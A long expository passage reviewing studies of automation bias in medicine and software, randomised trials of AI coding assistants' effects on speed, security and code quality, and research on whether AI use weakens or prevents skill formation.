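Approving a coding agent's actions combines these conditions, because the requests interrupt other work and nearly all of them are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused a clearly dangerous command that appeared among routine permission requests. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

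Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it published the figures to justify replacing most such requests with an automated check. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary developer. Testers who approved everything quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests, which could explain part of the decline. Even so, a refusal rate of 13.6% for a clearly dangerous command is low enough that an approval click alone is poor evidence that anyone checked the command.

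### Doctors given faulty advice

Medicine is a harder test of whether expertise protects people, because doctors have years of training and strong reasons to be careful. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

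The radiologists' accuracy depended heavily on whether the suggestion was right. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped considerably, but very experienced readers still misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

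These figures compare readers given correct suggestions with readers given wrong ones, without a baseline for readers working unaided. The correct suggestions presumably helped, so the fall from 82.3% to 45.5% probably exaggerates the harm the wrong suggestions did relative to that baseline.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, has a similar limitation. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual medical references. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors and gave the others recommendations without errors.

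Three reviewers who did not know each doctor's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. The doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those with some faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a confidence interval from about 8 to 20. The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

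Because only half of the recommendations were faulty, the average understates the effect of faulty advice. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, their first choice was correct in about 62% of the cases with faulty advice. That is a drop of nearly 29 points, but the doctors still reached the right diagnosis more often than not. They appear to have resisted bad advice much better than Shaw and Nave's participants did. Medical knowledge, access to references and more than twelve minutes per case could all have contributed. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course on AI, so the trial shows that such training does not fully protect doctors from bad advice, but it cannot show how much the training helps.

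Neither experiment can show whether people do worse with faulty advice than with none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that made this comparison. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect support made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI. The same review reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify independently, so they may rely on it most when they are least able to catch its mistakes.

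### Explanations and warnings

The most obvious remedy is to have the AI explain its answers so that users can check its reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a randomised experiment in which 101 radiologists each assessed 20 real cases that included at least one scan. Step-by-step reasoning improved the diagnoses most and helped the radiologists correct the model's errors, while a list of possible diagnoses increased the risk that they would follow bad advice.

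Other studies are less encouraging. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors answered on their own, then after seeing a model's answer, and again after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, the doctors' second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates give little idea of the effect's size, with a confidence interval for one odds ratio that runs from about 7 to nearly 7,000. The review of medical education likewise concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

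An explanation may help only if the user can compare it with something else, which would reconcile these results. A radiologist who reads that a scan shows fluid around the lung can look at the scan. A doctor with little experience of a rare blood disease has less to compare the reasoning with, and may find a longer answer more convincing. The plagiarism detector that Claude "repaired" also came with a long explanation, but the program's failing tests exposed the mistake. Reading an explanation also takes time, which is wasted if the reader cannot judge it.

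A tool can instead show the user how likely its answer is to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 72 doctors trained in AI. They each assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

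The doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit is probably real but could be small. They received the general accuracy figure and the individual warnings together, so the trial cannot show which of these improved their scores. The doctor has to do little more than glance at a coloured light and look more closely at the doubtful cases. Whoever pays to run three more models on every case bears most of the expense.

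Such a warning could save effort. Suppose 5 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and the light turns red for 4 of them and for 10 correct ones. A doctor who closely examines only the red cases has 14 to check instead of 100, and can still catch 4 of the 5 errors. But 10 of the 14 warnings are false, and after enough false alarms the doctor may start to ignore red lights, as people do with other alarms. The fifth error also gets a green light, which may make the doctor less likely to question it than if there had been no light.

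In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, half of the recommendations were faulty, so red lights would have been useful far more often than with a good tool in a hospital. The prevalence effect gives some reason to doubt that doctors would still heed them after a month in which nearly every light was green.

### Asking for the user's answer first

A more demanding remedy is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. In their 2021 paper *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos ran an experiment with 199 people to compare several ways of presenting an AI's suggestions. One version asked users to make their own decision before showing them the AI's. Another made them wait for the suggestion, and a third showed it only on request. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance more than showing the suggestion with an explanation did. The benefit was greater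 for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Users who answer a question before seeing the AI's answer have something to check a plausible suggestion against. If the two answers differ, they know that at least one is wrong. This method doesn't help when the user and the AI make the same mistake, as would often happen with the bat-and-ball problem, and it doesn't stop users from changing a correct answer to match a wrong suggestion. In the study of rare blood diseases, the doctors all gave their own answers first, and the model's biased answers still affected them.

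This takes much more effort than it does with a traffic light, because the user has to do at least part of the job that the tool was meant to take over. A doctor can write down a provisional diagnosis in a minute, but a developer who had to write a function before seeing the agent's version would have little reason to use an agent. Before reading the agent's code, the developer could instead list the cases that the function has to handle, which would take less effort. The retailer's developer might then have thought of customers without an email address, though the experiment did not test this.

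Users also dislike tools that make them work harder. Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. A company that chose between versions of its tool based on user preference would therefore tend to reject the ones that best helped users catch the tool's mistakes.

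## Randomised trials of speed and code quality

An easier tool may also give better results. To test this, researchers have run randomised trials that compare programmers' speed or code quality with and without AI. Some researchers also ask the programmers how well they think they did, to compare their impression of the tool with its actual effect.

### Two early trials of security

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly university students, five short tasks in which security mistakes are easy to make. They randomly assigned 33 to work with an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 to work without it. Both groups could search the web.

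| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Add commas to a number (C) | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant gave secure answers less often on four of the five tasks. Yet on every task they rated their answers, on average, as more secure than people without it rated theirs. One participant with the assistant asked for a function to sign messages and received insecure code that also lacked a line for loading a library. An error message exposed the missing line, so the participant added it, tested that the function could sign a message, and submitted the code. Nothing in that process would have revealed the security flaw.

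Participants who trusted the assistant less wrote safer code. On the file task, those with secure answers rated their trust in it at 1.5 on average, compared with 4.0 for those with insecure answers. People who know more about security may both trust the assistant less and make fewer mistakes, so this doesn't show that distrust made the code safer.

With only 14 people in the comparison group, each person accounts for seven percentage points. When Perry and colleagues pooled all five tasks and adjusted for experience, the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The assistant probably made answers less secure, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

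Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They gave 58 students up to two weeks to write a shopping list program in C, a language in which memory errors are common and often dangerous. Half of the students received suggestions from another Codex model as they typed. The researchers then read all the code and counted the security flaws, without knowing which group had written it.

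The researchers tested whether the AI group's rate of severe flaws per line could be more than 10% above the other group's. They could reject that possibility for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly could not for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). The 10% is a tolerance they borrowed from medical trials, not a measured increase. The AI group's average rate was lower than the other group's.

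The AI group had 2.21 severe flaws per function that compiled, against 2.09 in the other group. The gap in total flaws was larger, at 451 against 290, mostly because the AI group completed more of the assignment, with 204 such functions against 139. If a tool makes code easier to produce, people can end up with more flaws even when each line is as safe as before. The extra functions are also useful, so this is a reason to expect more checking work rather than to avoid the tool.

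The tasks probably explain much of the difference between the two trials. Signing a message safely depends on choosing the right library, and someone searching for one may see a warning that an assistant's user never sees. Handling memory in C depends more on care at every step, and the students in Sandoval and colleagues' trial made many mistakes even without an assistant. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm in their one C task. The assistants also differed, since one answered requests for whole solutions and the other offered short completions inside a program the student was already writing.

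Sandoval and colleagues traced the flaws in the AI group's code and found that people had written 60% of the lines and introduced 63% of the flaws. The model was therefore about as error-prone as its users. Accepting its suggestions did little to make a student's code less secure, but it might have made a security expert's code much less secure. The exit questionnaire asked about the students' backgrounds, not their confidence in their code, so the trial can't show whether the AI group was overconfident.

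### Slower work that felt faster

The clearest measurement of the gap between how much a coding tool seems to help and how much it actually helps comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

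Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that job. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers calculated

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

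so a positive figure means that AI made the work slower. Over 246 jobs, which took two hours on average, the change was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The raw difference was even larger, at 34%, but the jobs with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% allows for that.

On average, the developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. Before the trial, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning, who knew the design but not the result, predicted savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

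The developers generally judged time reasonably well. Their forecasts were a fair guide to which jobs would take longest, and screen recordings showed almost the same slowdown as the times they reported. But they did each job only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

They also noticed many of the AI's failures. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and all reported having to modify its code. They knew that the tool often went wrong, but still underestimated how much time its failures took up. Since they misjudged a loss of time that they experienced themselves and could have measured with a clock, there is little reason to expect users to do better at estimating errors they never notice.

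The developers may have mistaken less effort for less time. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and another that he hadn't really thought about some of the problems, though a third noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues consider the evidence for this explanation unclear. Someone can sensibly choose an easier way of working that takes a little longer, and is mistaken only if they believe it also saves time.

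The trial measured time and provides much less evidence about errors. The finished code looked similar in quality with and without AI. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes after review when they had used AI and nine minutes when they had not, a difference that could be due to chance. But 75% of them said that they read every line the AI wrote, and they spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed jobs reviewing and cleaning up its output. The similar quality was therefore found in code that experts had read and corrected, and does not indicate what quality the retailer's developer would get by skimming.

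The slowdown does not apply to all programming. The developers lost more time on the kinds of task they knew well, and found AI helpful where they were beginners. Other trials with different tasks found that AI saved time. Becker and colleagues cite one in which programmers built a simple web server 56% faster, and one at Google in which AI saved 21% of the time. In the largest trial, with 4,867 developers at three companies, those with GitHub Copilot completed 26% more tasks. Becker and colleagues object that such counts can rise when people split their work into smaller pieces, which is why they defined each task before randomising it.

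### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many programmers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which shares its name with an earlier OpenAI model. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) announced that the new data gave an unreliable signal and that they would redesign the study. The table shows METR's (2026) published estimates, where a minus sign means that work took less time with AI.

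| Developers | Period | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Those who returned | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New recruits | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR described the later figures as "a speedup of -18%" and one of −4%, wording that is easy to misread. The original group's estimate had changed from a slowdown to a speedup of about the same size, but the review *Vibe Coding* (2026) states that the follow-up left it "essentially unchanged". Both later intervals include zero, so the data alone do not establish that AI saved time.

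The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some jobs to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting jobs that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

Holding back a few such jobs can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has eight jobs that take two hours with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. AI would reduce the total from 56 hours to 20. If the developer submits only the eight short jobs, the trial will show no benefit from AI.

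METR had cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made the problem worse. Some developers were also less likely to finish jobs when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those jobs. Others found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR concluded that its estimates of the time saved are probably too low. It thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

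That conclusion is plausible, since the tools had improved and the returning developers' results had moved in the same direction. But METR also relied on conversations with participants, and in early 2025 participants would have reported a speedup that did not exist. A refusal to work without AI is hard to interpret for the same reason. Developers may refuse because AI saves them a lot of time, because working without it has become unpleasant, or because they wrongly believe it saves them time.

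TFD (2026) partly checked those beliefs by reanalysing the new data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. The estimated speedup was 6% over all jobs and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Their expectations thus seem to have been somewhat informative, which supports METR's view that the missing jobs were the ones where AI helps most. The 12% speedup is still modest, but it excludes the jobs that nobody submitted.

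METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models, and were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This is good evidence of progress between models on one task whose result is easy to measure. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it cannot show how much either model helps or whether users misjudge the benefit.

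METR's other recent work does not fill that gap. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked how much more value they created with AI, because time saved can be misleading when people take on different work. For example, a researcher might use AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that they would perhaps never have built by hand (METR, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* was not a trial, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

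### Whether other developers can work with the code

Code that is quick to write may still be hard to change later, and someone else may have to change it. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echoes of AI*, an experiment that ran from October 2024 to January 2025 with 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small recipe website, producing 39 solutions with AI and 37 without. The most popular tools were GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of those solutions at random and had to extend it without AI, so they would have to deal with any hidden problems in the code.

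The median time to finish the original feature was 30.7% lower for developers who used AI. In a statistical model, the estimated saving for habitual AI users was about 56%. This part of the study was not randomised, because the researchers let people who preferred AI use it, so they do not treat the result as proof that AI saved time. The developers who used AI had somewhat less experience in Java, the website's language, which should have slowed them down, but people who choose a tool are likely to be those who benefit most from it.

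The randomised phase found no significant difference in any of its four measures.

| Measure | Extending AI-assisted code | Extending other code |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average code quality (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of code covered by tests | 70% | 70% |
| Average self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

This is the strongest evidence in these trials against the suspicion that AI's convenience creates hidden problems for the next programmer. The researchers registered their plan in advance, most participants were professionals, and the people doing the later work had no AI to help them through confusing code. If anything, they finished sooner when working on the AI-assisted versions. Habitual AI users also felt more productive while writing the original feature and were faster, so the gap METR found between felt and measured speed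 is not universal.

A null result from 75 people does not rule out a real difference. The confidence interval for the difference in median time ran from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower. A 38-minute slowdown would be more than a fifth of the time the other group took. Borg and colleagues had calculated that this phase needed 128 people for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With 75 people, the chance was about 57% for a medium-sized effect and 17% for a small one.

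The quality score could also miss some problems. It comes from CodeScene, the company where Borg works, and it falls when a file contains patterns that make code hard to follow. Developers who extended AI-assisted code made overly complex sections worse in 55% of solutions, compared with 31% for the others, but they were less likely to pass too many simple values between functions (8% against 26%). These differences largely cancelled out in the average. The score also doesn't fall when there is more code to maintain. One developer used AI to add 10,788 lines for a feature that typically took fewer than 200, and received the second-highest score in that phase.

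The recipe website had about 2,500 lines of code, and nobody in the experiment had worked on it before. METR's developers knew their projects well, and each project was hundreds of times larger. AI could therefore have saved time in one setting and wasted it in the other. Studies also measure productivity differently, which makes their results harder to combine. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 productivity-related measures in studies of AI coding assistants, and a typical study used five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence does not yet support a simple answer for every setting.

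### Faults that a trial is too small to catch

Borg and colleagues compared only solutions that passed the acceptance tests. This made sense for a study of how easy working code is to change, but the retailer's merging function would have qualified too. None of these trials tracked the code in use to see what went wrong.

Rare faults would be hard to study even if the trials had looked for them. Suppose AI introduces a severe fault into one job in 1,000. METR's first trial included 136 jobs with AI, and there is about an 87% chance that none of them would contain such a fault. To have an 80% chance of detecting that AI doubles the rate of severe faults, from one job in 1,000 to two, a trial would need about 23,500 jobs in each group. At two hours per job and METR's lower rate of $50 an hour, paying the developers alone would cost about $4.7 million.

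Perry and colleagues could detect faults in a study of 47 people because they chose tasks likely to produce faults, as the designers of the cheating tests did. Their percentages therefore don't show how common faults are in ordinary work.

The tools have also changed faster than researchers can test them. The security trials used models from 2022, and Borg and colleagues finished collecting data before most developers had tried an agent. Newer models may well make fewer of the mistakes counted in these trials. But participants typed or pasted code in small pieces and often read it closely, so the results may not apply to someone who hands a whole job to an agent and reads only its summary.

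Faults can also build up over much longer than a trial lasts. The developers who extended the recipe website made one change each, typically in two or three hours. A real project accumulates hundreds of changes, and if each one adds a little complexity, they could eventually slow everybody down, as a study of 806 projects that adopted Cursor suggests.

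## Studies of whether using AI weakens skill

People who use an AI tool for months may come to understand their work less well, and they would then notice fewer of the tool's failures. Suppose a coding agent fails in 2% of uses and a developer notices half of the failures, or one in every 100 uses. If the developer's ability to read code declines until they notice only a fifth, they will see one failure in every 250 uses. The agent will seem more reliable to the developer, even though it fails as often as before.

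Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of practice, as Bainbridge feared would happen to plant operators. Someone who has used AI from the start may instead never acquire the skill. Researchers studying deskilling have to follow people who were already good at the work, but they can study failure to learn by comparing beginners who have AI with beginners who don't. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that even a professional programmer is still a learner when they pick up an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code).

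### Learning a new library with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied that situation in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 developers who used the programming language Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run, and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Everyone had written instructions and could search the web. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

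The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and supported the research. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance, although four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, compared with none in the AI group. Anthropic sells coding tools, so it had little commercial reason to want this result.

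The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a developer needs to work out why generated code fails. Shen and Tamkin think people learned debugging by making mistakes. Developers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio handles functions that have to wait for something, which the quiz covered. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the main result, because the researchers had not planned to break down the scores by question type.

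Developers with AI found the tasks easier but rated their learning lower than developers without AI did. Some said afterwards that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. The ease of the tasks therefore doesn't seem to have made them overestimate how much they had learned. In Shaw and Nave's study, by contrast, participants' confidence rose by more than their accuracy.

### Six ways of using the assistant

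Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
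| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the 67% for the group without AI, and those in the first three averaged 33%. But nobody assigned the developers to these patterns, and those who were more curious or more capable may have chosen to ask more questions, so the scores don't show that people can use AI without learning less as long as they ask for explanations. Comparing the better half of one group with the whole of the other is also unfair, since the better half of the group without AI would have beaten 67% too.

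The groups are also tiny. In the most striking contrast, people who only had the AI write code scored 39% and people who also asked about the code afterwards scored 86%, but the second group had two members. Anthropic accepts that the patterns do not show what caused the scores. Researchers could test this in a trial by assigning some people to ask for explanations and others to ask only for code.

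### Objections to the trial

The developers took the quiz straight after the tasks, so their scores may be a poor guide to what they would know a month later, as Anthropic acknowledges. Fan's review describes a longer experiment by Barcaui, in which 120 people took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. A loss can therefore last for weeks, at least for that kind of studying.

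Among other objections, the software engineer Sean Goedecke asks in *How does AI impact skill formation?* why the researchers used GPT-4o when much better models existed. The choice probably matters less here than in a test of reliability, because GPT-4o could already solve both tasks. A newer model might explain Trio better, but it would also make delegating everything easier. Shen and Tamkin did not test coding agents, but they expect agents to reduce learning further by leaving the user less to do.

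Goedecke also wrongly describes the AI group as having to use AI. The researchers prompted people to use the assistant but let them decide how, and only 16 of the 25 developers with usable recordings asked it to write code. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering and encouraging AI, and the loss might well have been larger if everyone had delegated the coding. On the other hand, participants in both groups each received a flat $150, were told to work as fast as possible, and had no reason to expect to need Trio again. Someone who had to maintain the code for a year would have more reason to ask how it worked.

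Goedecke's strongest point is about speed. Nine people in the AI group retyped the assistant's code by hand and four more retyped some of it, and he calculates that the rest were about 25% faster than people without AI. This comparison is no longer randomised, because it excludes people based on how they behaved, but it suggests that AI saved some users time that the average doesn't show. The retypers scored about the same as those who pasted, so retyping didn't help them learn. Goedecke accepts the main finding and considers it obvious that people learn less from work they hand over.

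### Giving up sooner

Using AI may also make people less willing to work on a problem by themselves. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments in which people recruited online worked on fraction problems or reading comprehension questions. Some had an assistant based on GPT-5. It already had the fraction problems and their solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The assistant was then removed without warning, and everyone had three more questions to do alone, any of which they could skip.

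| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group / others | Skipped: AI group / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment had a flaw that probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but the assistant could solve those problems for people in the AI group. As a result, they excluded 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened people with a short test before anyone had AI, and the exclusion rates were nearly equal. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to six, and the gap in skipping could have been due to chance.

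In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% for people who never had AI. Liu and colleagues note that these groups had similar scores on the opening test. But people who had the assistant and reported not using it solved 89%, well above the group without one, and having it available is very unlikely to have made them better at fractions. The people who chose different ways of using AI probably differed in some way that the opening test's three easy problems did not reveal. That difference could also explain part of the gap between asking for answers and asking for hints.

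These adults had learned fractions years earlier and are unlikely to have forgotten them in 15 minutes. Their pay did not depend on their answers, so some may have decided that three more problems were not worth the effort without the AI. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that ordinary effort feels excessive. If that also happens when people review a tool's output, they will check less thoroughly, but the experiments did not test this. They also can't show whether the effect lasts an hour or builds up over a year.

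### When help is cheaper

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) came closer to varying convenience itself. They gave 124 people puzzles that involved arranging six objects according to five rules. In the second of three phases, some participants could click a button to see where one object belonged. Each hint deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points from a bonus that paid 15 cents a point. The hints came from a simulated assistant and were always correct. The other participants had no help, and everyone worked alone in the first and last phases.

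People with cheap help asked for it about twice as often as those with expensive help (6.7 requests against 3.3). Everyone improved with practice, but the number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. We would expect this order if convenient help displaces learning, but the evidence is weak, because the difference between the groups with no help and cheap help passed only a lenient statistical test. In the last phase, all three groups were about equally accurate, but the group that had had cheap help was slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without help and 87 for the group with expensive help.

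How long people thought before asking for help predicted how much they improved, but how often they asked did not. Wu and colleagues estimate that a person who spent one more minute of the 20-minute middle phase working alone would be about 1.5% more accurate and 2.5% faster at the end. As in the other experiments, people chose how long to think, so the estimate may partly reflect differences among them. Their speed with help was also a poor guide to their ability without it. When Wu and colleagues predicted performance in the last phase from performance in the middle phase, they overestimated the people who had used help and underestimated those who had not.

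### Where AI did no harm or helped

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested whether a tool's design changes what its users learn. About a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints and held back the solutions, or without AI. Fan reports that the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. The version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127% and did not detectably lower exam scores. Because the researchers assigned students to the two versions at random, this is much better evidence for hints than patterns among people who chose for themselves how to use AI.

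The hints largely prevented the harm. With them, practice scores more than doubled, but exam results were merely no worse. A teacher who judged either tool by the practice scores would have overestimated it.

Some experiments found that AI helped people learn. Contractor and Reyes, whose experiment Fan also summarises, tested 211 people under supervision. People who had earlier been given an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on tests taken without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among those who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once it was gone. Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. These participants did the work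 themselves and the AI commented on it, unlike people who ask a chatbot for the answer.

Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites a call-centre study in which staff who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster when it stopped working than they had before they got it. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, AI improved the drats they wrote with it. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than colleagues who had not, but junior lawyers showed no average gain. The juniors' scores were more often either good or poor, possibly because AI helped some of them learn but replaced learning for others.

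### Practice records of competitive programmers

Yao's own study tests whether similar differences build up over years. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on problems and earn ratings in unsupervised contests. Yao could not see who used AI, and instead looked for a pattern that AI use might leave in practice records: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries after a failure. Yao also identified users who had taken part in two international competitions that ban AI, supervise their finals and admit people only through qualifying rounds.

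Among users with no record in those competitions, a pattern stronger by one standard deviation was associated with a rating gain after ChatGPT's release that was smaller by about 18 points, or about 6% of the average gain. Among users who had competed, there was no clear relationship. Among people in the university competition who had started contests since AI coding tools appeared, those whose practice had shifted further towards the pattern were instead on teams that solved slightly more problems without AI, about 0.16 more on an average of 4.8.

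Yao proposes that some people let AI do their practice while others use it to practise better, and that the qualifying rounds remove the first group. The results fit this explanation but are not robust enough to establish it. The favourable result comes from 67 people and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance unless one compares them with competitors who started earlier. When Yao included less active users, a stronger pattern was associated with smaller rating gains among past competitors too. It is also unclear whether the pattern reflects AI use. Established users did not change their habits when ChatGPT came out, and the difference between newer and older users was largest on hard problems, where AI was least likely to supply a correct first attempt.

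A programmer who solves most practice problems at the first attempt may be very skilled or may be pasting in generated answers, and an employer cannot tell which from the practice record alone.

### Doctors who had already mastered the skill

The main evidence that people lose a skill they already have comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than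 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for an average of 28 years.

Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, in examinations without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648. The fall of six percentage points has a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. If AI caused the fall, doctors became considerably worse within months at a task they had practised for decades. But the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so any loss of skill may have mainly affected the detection of less dangerous growths.

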